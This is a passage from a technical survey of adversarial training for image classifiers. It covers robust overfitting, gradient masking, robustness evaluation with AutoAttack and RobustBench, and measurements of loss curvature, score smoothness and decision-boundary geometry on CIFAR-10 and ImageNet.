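|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules made the curves less jagged, but robust accuracy still declined after its peak, and the peak was lower. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end of training, but it still fell substantially from one to the other.

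The effect distorted comparisons between methods. The TRADES figure of 56.6% came from weights saved before the decline, and it fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from choosing when to stop training.

This is a different failure from the collapse of single-step training, and preventing that collapse doesn't prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran FGSM with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without a collapse, but robust accuracy on the test images still slipped after about 30 epochs.

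### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trace the decline to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. Wheels rule out the eight other classes of CIFAR-10. A network that splits its prediction evenly between the two vehicles has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 2.3 for a guess among all ten classes, so learning about wheels lowers the loss a lot early in training. Later it keeps the loss from falling further, because wheels on a car also raise the score for lorries, and the training label gives lorries a probability of zero. Wei and colleagues argue that the network then gives up shared features for ones specific to a class, such as the roof of a car, and becomes easier to fool on new images.

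They measured this in the last layer of the network, where each class score is a sum of features multiplied by weights. For each class, they averaged these products over attacked test images and compared the classes' averages by cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes grew until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had shrunk markedly by the end of training. The change was smaller with small perturbation budgets, where robust overfitting is also milder.

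If this account is right, softer labels should also help, because they assign some probability to similar classes. When a second network supplied such labels, a method called distillation, the overlap hardly changed between the best epoch and the last. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. However, the evidence is mostly correlational. A network that memorises its training images might lose both shared features and robustness, without the first loss causing the second.

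### Stopping, averaging and adding data

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Choosing the stopping point on the test images would inflate the measured accuracy, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. An 18-layer network stopped this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost the same as the 53.3% at its best point during training. Standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end: 44.8% with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, 51.2% with cutout (masking part of each image) and 50.9% with mixup (blending pairs of images).

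Weight averaging adds to the gain from early stopping. Pan and Yao compared PGD training with and without averaged weights, in both cases using the epoch that did best on held-out images. Averaging raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, and increased training time by about 1% and 4%, respectively. It lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

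Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a second adversary that attacks the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \rho(\theta+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

After PGD has perturbed the images, the method moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss on them. It computes the training gradient at these shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Weights in such flat regions should work better on new images because they depend less on fine adjustments to the training set. The method adds roughly one forward and backward pass per batch, which is small compared with ten PGD steps.

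More data helped most in the tests of Rice and colleagues. They added 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, and the best robust accuracy rose to 59.8%. But accuracy varied so much from epoch to epoch that the average over the last five was only 52.9%, so early stopping was still necessary to get the benefit. Later work replaced the collected images with much larger numbers of synthetic ones.

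| Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within an epoch, while the network still resists the training attack | Ten-step PGD on held-out images every epoch; the cosine between successive attack gradients within the epoch | A shorter or noisier step, a step adapted to the curvature, or several PGD steps; restart from weights saved before the collapse |
| Robust accuracy on new images declines over many epochs, while it still rises on the training images | PGD accuracy on training and held-out images, plotted together | Keep the best held-out epoch, average the weights, perturb the weights, add data |

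## Testing whether the robustness is real

A stronger attack could always find more errors, so robust accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those.

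### Gradients that mislead the attack

PGD works only if the input gradient points towards perturbations that raise the loss. In gradient masking, such perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't point towards them, so PGD fails to find them and the network looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven depended on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

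Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Its designers trained the network against an attack they wrote for the encoding, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the scores, but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The network had trained only against the designers' weaker attack, and its accuracy fell to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding.

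Randomised defences mask the gradient because each gradient reflects only one random draw, so Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many draws. Other defences clean up the image with a long computation before classifying it, and gradients vanish or explode as they pass back through that computation. Athalye and colleagues attacked one of these defences by leaving the clean-up out of the gradient calculation.

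Masking can also arise without any special component. In a two-class network where the correct class scores 4 higher than the other, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the factor becomes 1/(1 + e⁴⁰⁰), about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which single precision rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. It was 79.7% accurate under a PGD variant that used cross-entropy, but 40.2% accurate under a set of four different attacks. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

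Adversarial training can still produce gradient masking. Maini and colleagues trained MNIST networks on perturbations from separate attacks in three norms, using many settings. Nearly all the networks stayed above 50% accuracy under gradient-based attacks. When the researchers added one attack that uses no gradients, only a tenth of the settings for one of the training methods gave more than 40% accuracy. The vulnerable networks tended to have thresholding filters in their first layer, like those in the original robust MNIST network.

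### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- Perturbations transferred from another network, or found without gradients, succeed more often than a direct attack. An attacker with full access could have used those perturbations too, so the direct attack must have missed them. Thermometer encoding showed this sign from the start, since transferred perturbations lowered its accuracy to 67% while the designers' own attack left 80%.
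- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. The attacker could then replace the image with one from another class, so every attack should succeed.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points near an image finds an error that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. Networks that have collapsed in single-step training can show this sign under FGSM.

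The original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the pattern expected of real robustness. FGSM left it 56.1% accurate, and accuracy fell further under PGD as the number of steps increased. Seven-step PGD perturbations transferred from a normally trained copy were much weaker, leaving it 86.0% accurate. Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in this defence and could not refute its claims, but they caution that masking may occur without the usual signs.

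### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defence have to choose the attack's step size, number of steps and loss, and can unintentionally choose badly. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines had overestimated robustness. They proposed AutoAttack to address this, a set of four attacks with the same settings for every model.

The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and they return to the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss designed to withstand the scaling problem:

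$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 4, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, this is −3/4, and it stays −3/4 if all the scores are multiplied by 100. AutoAttack uses a variant with a slightly different denominator that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, runs up to 5,000 random trials and uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

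Using several different attacks matters because each can fail badly alone. On each model, Croce and Hein compared every attack with the most successful one. The PGD version with the new loss was never more than 12 points behind, but the largest gaps for the other three were between 59 and 89 points.

The original CIFAR-10 network kept between 44.3% and 44.8% accuracy under each of the three gradient-based attacks, 53.1% under Square Attack, and 44.0% under all four together. The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with twenty-step PGD was therefore less than two points too high. This close agreement between simple and complex attacks is consistent with the network's loss being nearly linear around each image. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the 44% as the starting point for later progress on the RobustBench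 leaderboard.

The maintainers of RobustBench run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted model. They require a public paper that describes the method, and normally a copy of the trained network. They exclude classifiers that have generally zero input gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop while classifying. These three exclusions match the sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard, but they know of no standard test that is reliable for such models. Models with provable robustness are welcome, according to the RobustBench project description.

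A defence can defeat an attack with fixed settings, either by accident or because its designers tuned it to the test. One network that met all the entry conditions had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.4%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, which was a sign of the problem, and AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than another 0.2 points. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimum test. Athalye and colleagues recommend adding an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence by someone who has seen how it works. The maintainers of RobustBench invite such attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Their leaderboard has no ordinarily trained networks for comparison, a gap that *VanillaBench* (2026) aims to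 fill.

### Searching for the smallest successful perturbation

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one budget. A minimum-norm attack instead estimates each image's margin by looking for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For example, if the smallest perturbations it finds for five images are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 brightness levels out of 255, robust accuracy on those images is at most 80% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255. One set of searches therefore gives a curve for all budgets. The curve is an upper bound, since a better search might find smaller perturbations.

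In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several of these attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. To build the combination, they repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack improved the result most per unit of computation. They chose the attacks using 17 robust models and tested the combination on 13 others, with 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for each model.

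At the standard budgets, with up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models in ℓ2 and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. In ℓ1, it was at least as strong on ten models and lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.6 points on average. In ℓ∞, the most common test, it was at least as strong on only five models. AutoAttack remains the better choice for that norm because it was ahead by 0.2 points on average and used at most about 6,700 passes.

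The stronger reason to report the full curve is that model rankings change with the budget. Across the ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and across the ℓ∞ budgets, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. However, Scionis and colleagues show only one pair of ℓ∞ curves that cross at a budget larger than the standard one. Much of the ℓ∞ reshuffling probably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more. Their combination of attacks is entirely gradient-based, so it is unsuitable for models with masked gradients.

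All these tests give upper bounds on true robust accuracy, while certification gives a lower bound. A certified method counts an image only if it can prove that no perturbation in the set changes the prediction. The remaining images may still be robust, so the certified figure is often much too low, especially if the network was not trained for certification. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a certified robust accuracy of 93.3%, and AutoAttack left it at 94.0%, so the true value must lie between the two. In 2020, certified methods were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets, so for most networks only the upper bound is informative.

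### Outside the perturbation set

Even a proof of robustness covers only the set of perturbations it assumes. Maini and colleagues used PGD to train CIFAR-10 networks, each against attacks in a single norm, and tested them against attacks in three norms. They also tested a network trained with their own method against all three norms jointly.

| Test | Trained in ℓ∞ | Trained in ℓ2 | Trained in all three |
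|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 83.3% | 90.2% | 81.1% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 | 50.7% | 28.3% | 48.0% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 57.3% | 61.6% | 64.3% |
| ℓ1, budget 12 | 16.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Worst of the three | 15.6% | 27.5% | 47.0% |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks resists ℓ2 attacks well but ℓ1 attacks poorly. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the adversary move twelve pixel values across their whole range, more than thirty times as far as ℓ∞ training moved any value. Better ℓ∞ training has not removed this weakness. The CIFAR-10 model that Scionis and colleagues ranked first against ℓ∞ attacks kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255, but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12.

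The joint figures may also be too high. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a network that Maini and colleagues had trained against all three norms, and its ℓ∞ accuracy at 8/255 fell to 35.5%. Maini and colleagues had reported ℓ∞ accuracy of 42.5% or more for every kind of joint training, at a nearly identical budget.

Robustness can also end abruptly just past the training budget, as it did for the original MNIST network, which was trained at 0.3 in ℓ∞. This is probably because the network's thresholding filters block only smaller changes. Mądry and colleagues also reported that this network stayed quite accurate under ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5. Maini and colleagues trained the same architecture in ℓ∞ and measured 13.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, using a wider range of attacks, including some that don't use gradients. Masked gradients had probably made the original network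 look more robust in ℓ2 than it was.

A different question is whether robust networks categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with images on which robust networks disagree. They took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255 in ℓ∞ and gave the two classifiers in each pair different target classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that each classifier would confidently assign to its own target, which produced 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image.

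The four classifiers matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target them, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design partly explains the classifiers' scores. Each image targets two classifiers, and exactly one of them agrees with whichever class a person picks, so the average over the four has to be about 50%. A single classifier could still have scored well above 50%, and in simulations by Reznik and colleagues, one whose categories matched people's would have scored about 86%, but none of the four came close to that.

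In a second comparison, which avoids this constraint, Reznik and colleagues ran the images through 17 other robust models from RobustBench that had played no part in making them. The models' responses matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under PGD did not match people's responses noticeably better.

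These disagreements don't contradict the models' measured robustness, because the generated pictures were not confined to norm balls around natural photographs. Adversarial training doesn't directly constrain the decision boundary outside those balls. The study also included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that it does, at least for small images. People tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one when shown MNIST or CIFAR-10 images made so that the two would disagree.

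## What adversarial training does to the decision boundary, as measured

After adversarial training, the decision boundary lies further from typical images and is flatter near them. The loss also becomes closer to linear in the input, and the class scores change more slowly as the input changes. Researchers call all of these effects "smoothness", but a network can have one without the others.

### Three properties with one name

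- Boundary smoothness is low curvature of the decision boundary.
- The loss surface is nearly linear if the input gradient hardly changes within the perturbation set.
- Class scores are gradual if a small change in the input changes them only a little.

If a two-class network's scores differ by F = k·x₁, where x₁ is one input value, the boundary is the flat surface x₁ = 0 for any nonzero k. The scores change at a rate proportional to k, and the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−F)), has a second derivative of k²/4 at the boundary. Raising k from 1 to 10 makes the scores ten times steeper and the loss a hundred times more curved there, but the boundary stays flat. A curved boundary can also have an almost linear loss. If F = k(x₁² + x₂² − 1), the boundary is a circle of radius 1, and a small k makes the scores gradual and the loss almost linear without changing the circle.

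Measuring one property therefore gives only indirect evidence about the others. Most published measurements are of the loss or the scores, because the boundary is harder to measure.

### The loss becomes closer to linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the curvature of the loss. They took ResNet-18 networks that had been trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples for 20 and 10 epochs respectively. Starting from trained networks helped separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between training runs.

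The eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, are the curvatures of the loss in 3,072 perpendicular directions. They are all zero if the loss is exactly linear. For a ReLU network the exact second derivatives are misleading, because all the bending of the scores happens at the creases. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared the gradients at two points a short distance h apart:

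$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

This measures how much the gradient changes over a distance that matters to an attacker. The eigenvalues were averaged over 100 random test images. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones.

A simpler test picks two random points a and b in the ball around an image and a random fraction α, and compares the loss between the points with a straight-line estimate. Teymourian and colleagues give the formula, which comes from a 2024 training method by Rocamora and colleagues:

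$$E=\big|L\big((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)-(1-\alpha)L(a)-\alpha L(b)\big|^2 .$$

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports this error for 10,000 ImageNet images. Averaged on a log scale, the error was about 190 times smaller in a network trained against three-step PGD than in a normally trained one. The formula squares the gap, so the typical gap was about 14 times smaller.

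*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses 50 PGD steps to search for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from its linear approximation, since random points could miss it. The largest difference found was smaller in networks trained against stronger attacks.

### How curvature limits the margin

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived a bound that connects the curvature of the loss to the margin. Let g be the input gradient at a correctly classified image, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction becomes wrong. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the image, a perturbation of Euclidean length r raises it by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². The attack can't succeed until this reaches c, and solving for r gives

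$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

For a gradient of length 1 and a loss gap of 1, the bound falls as the curvature rises:

| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (the limit, c/‖g‖) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.36 |

(These numbers only illustrate the formula. With two classes and cross-entropy, the gap can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69.)

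A matching upper bound replaces ‖g‖ with the gradient's component along the most curved direction. The two bounds coincide when the gradient lies entirely in that direction. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. If the curvature in the example is 1, a cosine of 0.90 places the margin between 0.73 and 0.78.

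This alignment also makes a fall in the largest eigenvalue weak evidence that the boundary itself has become flatter. In a two-class network, the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the surfaces of equal score. Curvature in that direction means that the loss gets steeper toward the boundary, which can happen even when the boundary is flat, as in the example with F = k·x₁.

The bound also helps to reconcile these findings with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Even with no curvature, a gradient of length 10 gives a margin of only 0.1, so a linear loss is safe only if its gradient is also small. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* gives another bound that makes this explicit. A perturbation δ changes the loss by at most |δ·g| plus the largest departure from linearity, and both terms have to be small.

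### Penalising curvature without adversarial examples

Lower curvature might be a by-product of adversarial training and not the reason it works. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lowered the curvature directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), trains on clean images and adds the penalty

$$\gamma\,\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|^2,$$

where z is a unit vector in the direction of the FGSM step and γ sets the weight of the penalty. They chose this direction because the loss tends to be most curved there. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, they tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with twenty-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

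| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide, 28 layers | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Wide, 28 layers | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide, 28 layers | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The robustness of the CURE networks appears to be real. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients did worse than PGD. AutoAttack is harsher. Croce and colleagues list a CURE network at 38.5%, compared with 44.0% for the original adversarially trained one. (They label it as an 18-layer network, but its clean accuracy of 83.1% matches the wide one.)

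Lowering the curvature was enough to produce most of the robustness, which is good evidence that curvature is part of the cause. The remaining gap of 7.4 points on the smaller network is harder to interpret. Part of it may come from the training set-up, since the adversarial training figures are from Mądry and colleagues, who trained somewhat different networks from scratch. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that their settings for γ and h may have been poor, or that adversarial training also controls effects beyond the second derivatives. Their CURE network had eigenvalues very similar to those of the network they had fine-tuned on adversarial examples, so any real difference in robustness probably comes from something other than curvature.

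One candidate is the size of the gradient, which appears in both bounds but which CURE doesn't penalise directly. The penalty proposed in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* is based on the bound with both terms. Croce and colleagues list a wide 40-layer network trained this way at 52.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to TRADES at 53.1% and early-stopped PGD training at 53.4% on other wide networks. But in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured only 22.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD with the same type of penalty.

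CURE also doesn't isolate boundary curvature, because a network can reduce the penalty by making its scores less steep without moving the boundary, as when k falls from 10 to 1 in the first example.

### Class scores change more slowly

Yang and colleagues measured how fast the scores f change with the input. For each test image they searched the ball for the point with the greatest change in the scores per unit of distance, then averaged over images:

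$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x_i-x'\|_\infty}.$$

This is an empirical local Lipschitz constant, and a lower value means more gradual scores. The search used ten PGD-like steps, so the true values may be higher. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Training | Rate of change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
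| Penalty on nonlinearity | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

At these rates, a perturbation of 8/255 could shift the ordinary network's ten scores by a total of about 13, but the adversarially trained network's by about 0.8.

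Networks whose scores change more slowly are generally more robust, but the gradient penalty is an exception. It gave nearly the same rate of change as plain adversarial training but half the robust accuracy, probably because the rate matters only relative to the gap between scores. If no score changes by more than L per unit of distance, the prediction is safe up to a distance of at least the gap divided by 2L. A network whose scores change slowly can therefore still be fragile if those scores are close together. In the corresponding table for a reduced version of ImageNet, TRADES with a weight of 1 had a rate more than seven times that of plain adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was only 2.4 points lower.

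Other measurements show the same overall trend. Croce and colleagues compared wide 28-layer networks from RobustBench and found that the ordinarily trained one had the fastest-changing signals at every layer. Among a larger set of robust networks, those with slower-changing outputs tended to have higher robust accuracy. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes guaranteed upper limits on the rate of change, so a network can't look smooth just because a search was weak. At 20 MNIST inputs and eight ball sizes, the average limit was always lower for a robustly trained network than for an ordinary one.

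### Lower confidence

Robust networks also tend to assign lower probabilities to the classes they predict. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) paired 71 robust networks from RobustBench with networks they trained in the ordinary way, using the same architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust networks were generally less confident even on clean images, whether they were right or wrong. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones.

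This lower confidence may not be better calibrated, meaning closer to the network's actual accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error of 0.19 for robust networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 for ordinary ones. The 0.67 can't be the usual calibration error, because a network that is right about 95% of the time and nearly always confident has an error of about 0.05. Croce and colleagues found an error of 0.04 for an ordinary network and an average of 0.21 for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Most of these robust networks were not confident enough, and rescaling the scores removed much of the difference.

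Rescaling changes a model's confidence without moving its decision boundary, so low confidence is not a form of robustness. It can, however, make a model appear robust by masking gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* found this effect in language models with either extremely low or extremely high confidence. A simple rescaling removed the apparent robustness of the overconfident models, but it worked less well on the underconfident ones because a suitable scale was harder to find.

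### Similar robustness, different margins and smoothness

Two networks can be about equally robust and still differ in how they respond to an attack. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Bridged adversarial training*, trained one CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training and another with TRADES. Under 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, the first network's accuracy was 53.9% and the second's was 53.0%.

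Kim and colleagues then compared margins and smoothness. They defined margin as the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, so it is a gap between outputs, not a distance to the boundary. They measured smoothness by the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs. Models trained with plain adversarial training had larger margins, often close to 1, than models trained with TRADES, but their outputs changed more under attack.

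They traced the smaller margins to the TRADES penalty, which a network can reduce by being less confident on the clean image. In the earlier example, the correct class had a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. If the clean probability drops slightly while the attacked one stays fixed, the divergence falls by 1.79 times the drop and the clean loss rises by 1.11 times the drop. Becoming less confident therefore lowers the total loss for any penalty weight above about 0.62. Kim and colleagues proved that the penalty always favors lower confidence on the clean image when the attack has lowered the probability of the correct class.

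The result fits the measurements of Yang and colleagues, who found that TRADES with a weight of 6 had half the rate of plain adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, with 8.9 for TRADES and 22.1 for plain adversarial training. A large reduction in this kind of smoothness measure can thus raise robust accuracy by several points or fail to raise it at all.

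### Measuring distances to the boundary

Pictures of the boundary usually show a two-dimensional slice of input space through an image. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, show that the same boundary can look flat in one slice and highly curved in another. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary usually appears far from the image, even though an adversarial example may be very close in some other direction.

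*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for the directions in which the boundary is nearest. For each image, an optimiser found a very small perturbation that changes the prediction. It then found the smallest one it could at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. Every perturbed image had to stay within the valid pixel range. The method was applied to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly.

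The paper compares an ordinary 50-layer residual network with an adversarially trained copy that had a training budget of 0.5. All distances are in ℓ2. The table gives the share of images whose boundary lay beyond a given distance, calculated from the accuracies in the paper's appendix.

| Distance | Ordinary: nearest direction | Ordinary: tenth direction | Adversarial: nearest direction | Adversarial: tenth direction |
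|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Adversarial training raised the median distance to the boundary, estimated by interpolation, from about 0.11 to about 0.84. The measured distances grew, although the abstract can be read as saying that they shrink. The search gives only upper bounds on the true distances, but it seems to have worked well. At a distance of 0.5, the adversarially trained network's implied accuracy is 65.4%, lower than the 69.2% that Croce and colleagues list under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same network, tested on far more images.

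The ordinary network's boundary was close in many directions at once. Even in the tenth direction, it lay within 0.25 for 89% of images. Paiton and colleagues also tried random directions between the ones they had found, and the distance grew smoothly and slowly as they included more of them. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets. The distances varied less in the adversarially trained network. But Paiton and colleagues left out random directions that reached the edge of the valid pixel range before the boundary. This removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, and may have made the boundary seem closer and more regular than it is.

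### Measuring the curvature of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured boundary curvature with the shape operator from differential geometry. If F is the score of the correct class minus that of a competing class, the boundary between them is where F = 0. At a point on the boundary, the gradient of F is perpendicular to the surface, and for a CIFAR-10 image the other 3,071 directions are tangent to the surface. The shape operator is, apart from its sign, the matrix of second derivatives of F in those tangent directions, divided by the length of the gradient. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, which are all 1/R for a sphere of radius R and all zero for a flat surface.

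Dividing by the gradient separates the shape of the boundary from the steepness of the scores. If all scores become 100 times larger, so do the second derivatives and the gradient, and the curvature stays the same. The second derivatives have to exist, so Paiton and colleagues used networks with a smooth activation function, ELU, instead of ReLU.

One paper argues that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were wrong, and tests this on spheres, whose curvature is known. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis correctly removes the direction perpendicular to the boundary only if the gradient has length 1. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, with a true curvature of 0.1, the formula's average error was about 150,000.

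A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues does much better on the same test. In all nine cases, its average error was the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, as expected if the formula gets every curvature right but adds a zero for the perpendicular direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, the error would be about 0.03%. The correction also doesn't affect the 2018 eigenvalues of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, because they describe the loss and not the boundary.

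(The derivation by Paiton and colleagues itself contains a wrong index in one mixed second derivative. The sphere test could not detect this, because a sphere's mixed derivatives are zero. The affected term vanishes if one of the axes points along the gradient, so the slip need not have changed the results.)

Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundary's curvature for 50 images, at up to ten boundary points each. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks both had positive and negative curvatures at every point, but the adversarially trained network's boundary was clearly flatter. This was true near adversarial examples and on the stretches of boundary between pairs of test images, and the difference was larger near the adversarial examples. The networks' curvatures also differed more in directions in which the boundary was close than in random directions. In the ordinary network,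 the boundary tended to curve away from the image on either side of the nearest point.

They repeated the study on a much wider 70-layer network, measuring curvature on only ten images. The curvature results were similar. Training method affected both distance and curvature far more than architecture did.

### Which classes lie nearby

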